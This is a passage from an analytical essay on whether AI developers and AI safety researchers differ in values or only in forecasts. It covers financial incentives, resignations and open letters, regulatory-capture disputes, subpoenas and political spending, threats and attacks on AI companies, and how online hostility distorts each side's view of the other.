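DeJong and colleagues studied nearly 280,000 American doctors in *Pharmaceutical Industry-Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (2016). Those who had accepted even one meal from a company promoting a particular drug prescribed that drug more often, though most of the meals cost less than $20. The link might exist because companies prefer to feed doctors who already like their products.

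Carey, Lieber and Miller (2021) followed the same doctors over time in *Drug firms' payments and physicians' prescribing behavior in Medicare Part D*. Doctors prescribed more of a company's drug in the months just after the company paid them. Before the payment, their prescriptions had followed the same trend as those of unpaid doctors. This is good evidence of conversion, at least in behaviour. But when major drugs lost their patents, doctors whom the makers had paid moved patients to cheaper generics just as quickly as other doctors did.

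Sponsored research is also more likely to favour the sponsor. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined many earlier comparisons and found that studies sponsored by a product's manufacturer were 27% more likely than others to find that it worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The sponsored studies were generally no worse on standard checks of method. Bias may instead come from the choice of question, what the product is compared with, or how researchers word their conclusions. Safety researchers at an AI company could similarly run sound tests but skip those most likely to embarrass their employer.

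These figures don't measure how much money affects beliefs about AI, but two differences suggest that bias could be greater there than in medicine. A later trial can show that a drug doesn't work, whereas nobody can repeat the arrival of superintelligence to see how often it ends badly. Shares in an AI company can also be worth far more than a $20 meal.

People with a financial interest may still be right. Drug companies choose to test medicines they have reason to think will work, so some sponsored trials have favourable results because the medicine is good. A company that sells smoke alarms gains when people fear fires, but fires are still dangerous. We should give less weight to the word of someone who stands to gain, but treat their arguments and test results like anyone else's if other people can check them.

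### The interests of safety researchers

Safety researchers have interests too, and these don't all favour the same conclusion:

| Interest | Who has it | What it makes convenient to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in an AI company | Builders and the company's safety staff | The company can manage the danger, or is safer than its rivals |
| Grants for work on AI risk | Safety researchers outside companies | The danger is serious and their research can reduce it |
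| Status among colleagues | Both groups | Whatever their colleagues already think |
| Enjoyment of machine-learning work | Builders and many safety researchers | Progress on safety requires experiments with the newest models |

A researcher who lives on grants for preventing catastrophe could lose both income and friends by deciding that catastrophe was very unlikely. Since a few large funders pay for much of this work, disagreeing with them about which dangers matter may also put a researcher's funding at risk. A safety researcher at an AI company may have the opposite problem. If she decides that the company should stop training models, following her advice would lower the value of her shares and perhaps end her job.

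Many safety researchers trained in machine learning and like doing it, so they may find it easy to believe that the best way to make AI safe is to do more of it. A long pause would also deprive them of new models to study. But most of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey supported a pause or a dramatic slowdown, so this interest evidently doesn't determine what most of them think about slowing down. It may have more influence on which safety projects they choose.

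People on each side can explain away the other's views by pointing to money. Even if we discount both sides' opinions for this reason, we still have to judge their arguments. What people say or do against their own interests is better evidence of what they believe.

### Resignations and letters

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he said he had been disagreeing with its leaders about the company's "core priorities" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). His team had been "struggling for compute", despite OpenAI's pledge to provide it. More compute might have ended that part of the dispute, so it looks like a difference in working priorities.

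Lawfare concluded that OpenAI was probably no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. The two-company game suggests that OpenAI's leaders may instead have taken the risk seriously but worried more about falling behind. Leike then joined Anthropic, which also trains frontier models, so he had evidently not decided that nobody should build them.

The next month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight (DailyAI, *Former OpenAI employees publish ‘Right to Warn’ open letter*, 2024). They wanted employees to be free to raise concerns publicly until an adequate process for reporting them existed.

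Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The four who still worked there all signed anonymously, while five of the seven who had left gave their names. This is only suggestive with so few people, but we would expect it if employees feared that criticism would harm their careers. Public statements by current staff may therefore understate their concern.

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Amodei and senior executives at several companies signed it. Even with their employers' leaders on the list, 267 signatories, or 24% of the total, chose to stay anonymous, according to a copy that a GitHub user saved that evening, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

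Signing this letter committed people to much less than resigning would have. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter called only for the tools to slow development if necessary, not for a pause. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the effort but expected the need to arise "at some point in the future". Some signatories went further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

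The letter is good evidence that many builders and safety researchers see competition as a shared problem. It doesn't show how many of them would accept lower pay or a smaller company to solve it, or how many of their colleagues saw the letter and declined to sign.

Coxon did accept a loss by leaving Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of its shares. He told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which answers the suspicion that talk of extinction is meant to advertise powerful products. He still had shares in OpenAI, but he had accused that company of irresponsibility too.

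Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He worried about what it would do later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His complaint was largely a prediction about incentives, and it could be correct even if everyone at the company had excellent values.

In November, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

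This seems to conflict with Marks's remark that senior employees are more worried. Both could be true if he meant experienced researchers and they meant top management, or if the companies differ. Neither impression comes from a survey, and alarmed people may be more willing to talk to a reporter.

The companies denied that they would put profits first. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed to a recent delay in training.

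### Amodei's proposals and "regulatory capture"

When Amodei called for slower development on 12 September 2026, Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On 29 September the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House. By early December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). In the original game, neither company has a reason to keep a voluntary promise like this.

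On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and controls on the pace of frontier development. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government would also be able to block a model's training or release. Amodei wrote that the only way to make every company comply was "to mandate it in law".

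The proposed evaluators inside companies could report whether a rival was really slowing down, which would make it easier for companies to trust each other. The proposed legal penalties would make racing less attractive even to a company that trusted nobody.

Acting alone, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks and already observes a 14-day version of the speed limit, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). A company that wants to slow down but fears being overtaken would wait a short time alone and ask for a longer wait that applied to everyone. A company that mainly wanted to burden its rivals might do the same, though it would have less reason to delay its own training.

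David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture", in which powerful companies shape regulation to serve themselves. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the plan's fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. A hypothetical $10 million compliance bill would be 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, and half for one with $20 million.

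The strength of this objection depends on which models the law would cover. Amodei describes his plan as legislation for frontier AI, and an exemption for small models would remove much of the burden that worries Sacks. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially those that people can download and modify, and an exemption that protected start-ups would not address that danger.

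Different parts of the plan would also help or hurt different companies. As Sacks says, the cost of audits would burden small firms most. The speed limit would most hold back whichever company had the best model for doing AI research, though it would also make it harder for others to overtake that company. If Amodei wanted only to protect Anthropic's lead, that would explain the audits better than the speed limit.

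Some people outside Sacks's side of politics are also suspicious of the companies. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants the government to regulate AI without leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". But on the day Amodei published them, Altman and Greg Brockman also proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, under which companies would have to prove their safeguards before going further.

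Executives seeking regulatory capture and executives sincerely worried about AI can also ask for the same rule. In the two-company game, an enforced rule raises each company's result from 1 to 3, so a selfish executive and an altruistic one would both want it. The commercial benefit is a reason for people outside the companies to help write the rule, but it doesn't show that Amodei's fears are false or that the rule would be bad for everyone else.

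### If they exchanged jobs

To apply the position test, suppose that Sacks ran Anthropic and Amodei invested in start-ups. They might well swap views about fixed costs, since Sacks, as a venture capitalist, also has a professional interest in that question. But they could still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, they acquired investors, customers and competitors of their own. They still warn about the dangers of AI, but they now compete to build the most capable models. Amodei acknowledges "a real tension", because leading the field gives Anthropic more influence over other companies' safety practices but also speeds up development. Incentives may explain much of this conduct, but we can't attribute all of it to them, because the founders already believed that safety research required powerful models.

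Coxon's case is different because he objected to the race while Anthropic was still paying him to take part in it. Evan Hubinger and Marks shared many of his fears but stayed, so working there did not lead all three to the same decision.

Removing competition would probably narrow the dispute over speed, because executives at the leading companies say they would go more slowly if everyone did. It would not fully resolve the disagreement with people who want development to stop. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A ban that reliably bound every country would address his fear that authoritarian states would build AI first. But even if Anthropic had no competitors, he would still expect great benefits from AI and think people can build it safely.

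## Hostility in public and online

When David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", he was making a claim about Amodei's motives as well as the plan. Safety-focused researchers do the same when they attribute a builder's decisions to greed. Some organisations have also used subpoenas and campaign money against their opponents, and a few individuals have threatened or attacked people at AI companies. An observer could easily conclude from this hostility that the two sides want different things.

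### Insults and suspected motives

Besides "doomer", accelerationists use "decel", short for decelerationist, for anyone who wants to slow AI down. According to eNCA, Andreessen, Sacks and their allies also fight on X against what they call a well-financed doomsday "cult". "Doomer" mocks a forecast, "decel" mocks a policy, and "cult" implies that people believe out of devotion rather than evidence, but none of these words is about what safety researchers ultimately value.

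Critics of builders more often accuse them of recklessness or greed. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all" (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, *Gambling with our lives*, 2026). This is closer to an accusation about values, because Coxon was saying that builders see the danger and carry on regardless. But he attributed this to their feeling locked in a race, which is a matter of incentives.

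After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, some of the board's critics blamed ideology. Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, wrote in The Information that the board members' "religion of 'effective altruism'" could have delayed the benefits of AI. The employees who demanded Altman's return wrote that the directors lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". Later evidence suggests that the board had lost trust in Altman, so Khosla's explanation was probably wrong. Investors and employees stood to lose a lot of money, and the board had told them very little about its reasons.

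Sacks's best-known attack came in October 2025, when he was the White House's adviser on AI. Jack Clark of Anthropic had written in an essay that AI was "more akin to something grown than something made" and that its makers did not fully understand it. Sacks accused him on X of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and that the two sides really disagree about the technology. Sacks saw gradual progress and a competitive market, and thought events had already disproved predictions of disaster. Clark thought it was too early to say, because AI might learn to improve itself.

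Within days, the argument was also about party politics. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Hoffman, whose firm had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". Sacks called Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, complained of an "AI safety industrial complex" and said that the safety lobby had traditionally allied with the left. Amodei replied by praising Vice President JD Vance's comments on AI.

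Anthropic's critics on the safety side had almost the opposite complaint from Sacks, who thought the company was exaggerating the danger of AI for profit. Liron Shapira, a safety commentator, accepted that its employees were genuinely worried but thought they were making the danger worse. He called Anthropic's mission hypocritical and said that "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

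### Subpoenas and campaign money

In early August 2025 OpenAI served two subpoenas, legal orders to hand over evidence. One was for the safety non-profit Encode and the other was for its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). Encode had criticised OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company and had helped draft SB 53, a California law that requires AI companies to be more open about safety. *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* (The Decoder) reports that Calvin said the company wanted his communications about the bill with lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees.

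Calvin called this intimidation. OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, and Calvin believed the company was using it as a pretext to suggest that Musk was behind all its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had sided with Musk in the case and that OpenAI wanted to find out whether competitors were backing Encode. He said that serving subpoenas through a sheriff was standard procedure. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode or had ever spoken to it. Tyler Johnston, whose watchdog group The Midas Project received a similar demand, said that if OpenAI had simply asked, he would have told it that Musk did not fund him, though he wished Musk did.

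At least seven non-profits critical of OpenAI received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was the San Francisco Foundation, which objected to OpenAI's restructuring out of concern for philanthropy and the use of charitable assets. So the dispute was partly about control of a very rich charity, and not every subpoenaed organisation was a safety group.

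Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He thought Musk really was out to get the company, but he also thought OpenAI should avoid becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *OpenAI #15*, where he accused the company of paranoia and bad faith.

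OpenAI's opponents have used the courts too. In November 2025, a member of the defence team for Stop AI, a group that protests at the company's offices, served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). Musk has also sued OpenAI, though he runs a rival company.

Both sides also spend money on elections. In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were backing Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. That November the network chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety bill. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. By September,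 according to eNCA, Anthropic was leading an effort to match the spending of Marc Andreessen and his allies.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that safety groups had also begun recruiting popular video-makers to warn people about AI. The newspaper expected viral warnings to cause trouble for the industry's political committees because most Americans already support rules for AI.

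Donations show which laws donors want, but not why. Brockman backed a fund that opposes strict regulation, yet in November 2026 he and Altman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. He may have changed his mind about the danger, or he may oppose state laws but accept limits that bind every company.

### Threats and attacks

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices. According to Goldman, callers had told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up non-violence. In a public statement that Techdirt reproduced, Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat but had alerted security staff at the major AI companies. Kirchner was still missing the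 following April.

The most serious incident came on 10 April 2026. Authorities allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home at about 4 a.m. and set a gate on fire. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was hurt, according to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Police found a document on him that discussed "our impending extinction" and contained threats against Altman. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

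Five days later a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of the company's executives was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. He left without becoming violent and was not arrested. That month a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened its employees' children. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) reported in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* that San Francisco police had responded to several threats against Anthropic and OpenAI staff.

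Not everyone who attacks the AI industry fears extinction. Duffy, in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, describes reports that three days before the attack on Altman's house, someone fired shots into an Indianapolis councilman's home and left a note reading "no data centers". Many opponents of data centres worry about electricity, water or noise rather than superintelligence.

The organised groups condemned the attack on Altman. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the most dangerous AI development, confirmed that Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on its public forum over about two years. The group said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that none explicitly called for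 violence, but that its moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. He had never held a role in the group or attended an event. When he asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, the group said it would, and he stopped posting.

Some anonymous users did celebrate. Duffy found people on X who called the attack "justified", and one who called the attacker a hero. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Mowshowitz wrote that he found the worst reaction in an Instagram comments section, far from where safety researchers gather. He also pointed out that threats against Republicans and Democrats had risen in recent years, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

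No one seems to have reported a comparable attack on a safety researcher by a supporter of faster AI development. Safety advocates have faced subpoenas and insults, and after April 2026 some critics blamed them for other people's violence.

### Whether warnings encourage violence

San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, responded to the attack by asking the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised groups like PauseAI, told Goldman that young and anxious people "can be radicalized by apocalyptic AI rhetoric", even if nobody calls for violence. Tech Policy Press' *Less apocalyptic rhetoric can help mitigate anti-tech violence* compares this with other extremist movements, whose followers came to think that ordinary moral rules no longer apply when the end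 is near.

Safety advocates reply that campaigns give frightened people a peaceful way to act. PauseAI argues that without them, these people would be isolated, with nobody to urge restraint. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, distinguishes people who want to regulate or pause a technology from those who want to destroy it. He also thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups, and warns that ignoring their concerns can feed resentment.

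Warnings might well influence someone who is already unstable, but that doesn't affect whether the warnings are true. An engineer who correctly reports that a dam is about to fail may frighten someone into attacking its owner. She should choose her words carefully, but staying silent would not make the dam safer. One criminal case can't show how often warnings have this effect, especially when the suspect may have been psychotic.

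Critics also argue that anyone who truly expected AI to kill everybody would be bombing AI companies, so those who don't must be insincere. *You can't trust violence*, a post by a safety advocate on the forum LessWrong, mentions this taunt and rejects violence. A forecast alone doesn't determine what someone will do. A person who expects catastrophe may also think that murder is wrong, that it would discredit the cause and that another executive would take the victim's place. Evan Hubinger thinks there is a serious chance of extinction, and he works at Anthropic. The person who attacked Altman's home may have shared that forecast, but the attack isn't evidence of what other people who hold it value.

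### Why a forecast can sound like a value

Scott Alexander's 2018 essay "Conflict vs. Mistake" describes two ways of understanding political disagreement. Mistake theorists see politics as like medicine, with society as the patient and everyone as a doctor arguing about the diagnosis, so they favor better evidence and debate. Conflict theorists see politics as a struggle between groups with opposed interests. They regard debate as a distraction because they think the other side already knows what it is doing.

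Albergotti is a mistake theorist about Sacks and Clark, while Sacks is a conflict theorist about Clark. A safety researcher who thinks builders deny the danger only because they own shares is a conflict theorist too. Even if conflict theorists are right, the two sides may have the same final values, just as two companies can be in conflict because both want to lead the market.

Conflict theories are also hard to correct through argument. If Sacks believes that Clark's warnings are a strategy, a more alarming essay from Clark will look to him like more of the same strategy. Similarly, a builder who publishes reassuring test results is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks the company's desire for profit influenced them.

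Disagreement about forecasts can make another person's conduct look monstrous even when nobody's values differ. Suppose two people care only about how many of the eight billion people now alive survive, and have to decide whether to launch an AI system now or in a year. Both assume that waiting would remove the whole risk of extinction and that the system, if it works, would prevent all of the 62 million deaths expected that year. They disagree only about the risk of launching now:

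| | Worried person | Unworried person |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that launching now kills everyone | 10% | 0.01% |
| Expected deaths from launching now | 800 million | 800,000 |
| Expected deaths from waiting | 62 million | 62 million |
| Preferred choice | Wait | Launch |

The worried person thinks that launching now would cause more than 700 million extra deaths. The unworried person thinks that waiting would cause about 61 million. Each could accuse the other of indifference to millions of deaths, much as Andreessen accuses people who want to slow AI down. But they have the same values, and would agree on whether to wait if they agreed about the risk.

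When a person who is worried about AI and one who isn't judge each other's motives, each forgets to use the other's forecast. The accusation "You would let 61 million people die" is true only on the unworried person's figures, because on the worried person's figures waiting saves lives.

### Misjudging the other side

People tend to think their political opponents are more extreme than they really are. For *The Perception Gap* (2019), the non-profit More in Common surveyed about 2,100 Americans. Democrats and Republicans thought that about 55% of the other side held extreme views, but the true figure was about 30%. The gap was wider among people who posted about politics on social media.

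Social media may contribute to this by showing people an unrepresentative sample of their opponents. "Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media" (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) examined 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American politicians and news organisations. With each extra word about the other side, such as "liberal" in a post by a Republican, the odds that someone would share the post rose by 67%. Brady and colleagues (2021) followed 7,331 Twitter users and found that those who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage expressed more of it later.

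Selective sharing can make a small hostile minority look large. Suppose that 5 of every 100 posts by safety researchers are hostile to builders, and that people share each hostile post ten times as often as the others. If builders see only what others share, about a third of what they see will be hostile (50 of every 145 shares). They may then overestimate how common hostility is among safety researchers, even though every post they saw was real.

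These studies are about American party politics, and we don't have comparable figures for arguments about AI on X or Reddit. The effect may be smaller among people who work in the same buildings and have mutual friends. But alignment researchers misjudged even their own colleagues' opinions in AE Studio's survey, so knowing people personally evidently doesn't prevent mistakes.

One such mistake became public after the attack on Altman's home. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global policy, told the San Francisco Standard that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, objected on X that it was bad to lump all critics of AI together as "doomers". He then read Lehane's full remarks and changed his impression of them, according to Duffy. Lehane, he now thought, had been clear that people had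 legitimate reasons to have questions. Wolfe and Lehane work for the same company, and Wolfe still misjudged him on the basis of an incomplete quotation. (OpenAI directed Duffy to the correction, which was in the company's interest.)

### Does hostility show that values differ?

Someone might argue that builders and safety researchers must have different values, because they attack each other and people attack those whose values they reject.

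The two sides do attack each other, but the loudest people are mostly investors, executives, officials and campaigners. The engineers and researchers in these cases more often object to their own side's behaviour, as Achiam and Wolfe did. Most of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey thought that safety work was compatible with making AI more capable. Even fewer people have been accused of violence, and the main groups have disowned them. So we can't assume that most members of either group feel this hostility.

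It is also doubtful that people mainly attack those whose values are furthest from their own. In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht notes that Sacks repeatedly denounces effective altruists and safety advocates, even though other opponents of the AI industry, who object to lost jobs or present harms, are often much less friendly to technology. If Sacks chose his targets by how much their values differed from his, he would probably attack those critics more. Leicht suggests that quarrels within Silicon Valley are part of the explanation.

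The same thing happens on the safety side. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told Goldman that she "kicked out" the founders of Stop AI because they wanted to break the law in their protests, though both groups want to stop dangerous AI development. Shapira directed some of his strongest criticism at Anthropic, the company whose leaders talk most about the dangers he fears. People can feel angrier with someone who shares their concerns but acts wrongly than with someone who never shared them.

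Hostile people may also be wrong about what their opponents value. Khosla blamed the OpenAI board's beliefs for a decision that probably had other causes, and Sacks accused Clark of acting strategically, though at least one experienced reporter considers Clark's concern sincere. Insults are better evidence when they respond to something a person has said about values. Michael Druggan's "selfish" did, because he and the parent he was answering had both said what they wanted. Those statements would show that their values differed even if he had been polite.

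### How hostility could create the difference

Koçak and colleagues found that disputes about existential risk are mainly about causes and forecasts, but they warn that these disputes "may harden into conflicts of identity and value". They didn't measure whether this happens, but it is plausible.

A builder who thinks the chance of catastrophe is very low may get a reputation as an accelerationist, and her friends, investors and online followers may come to expect her to defend that position. If new evidence then suggests that the danger is greater than she thought, saying so would be more difficult for her than it would have been at the start, and she may look harder for flaws in the evidence. After some years, she may want her side to win even when she no longer has much idea whether it is right. The same could happen to a safety researcher whose reputation and friendships depend on predicting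 disaster.

Agreement on the forecasts would have ended the dispute between these two people at the beginning, but it might not by the end, because each has come to care about defeating the other for its own sake. Someone who first measured their values at that point would find a real difference and might wrongly conclude that it had caused the quarrel. If Stevenson was right about how group pressures affect attitudes, such people might come to want different things before they changed any of their forecasts.

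Party politics would make this more likely. If voters came to see AI safety as a cause of the left, as Krishnan described it, many conservatives would have a reason unrelated to AI to reject it. Amodei's praise for Vance may have been an attempt to prevent that. The rival political funds could divide voters further, but Andreessen and his allies give money to candidates from both parties, which may keep the issue from becoming partisan.

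The camps had not fully hardened by late 2026. Altman and Musk, who had just fought each other in court, both backed Amodei's call for slower development that September, and more than a thousand employees of competing companies had signed a joint letter in July. This would have been difficult for people whose identity depended on opposing one another.

Researchers could look for hardening in the almost eight years of podcast transcripts that Koçak and colleagues used. If it is happening, evaluations should make up a growing share of the root disagreements, and guests should become less willing to name evidence that would change their minds. A change in who appears on the programme could produce the same pattern, so it would be best to compare early and late interviews with the same people.
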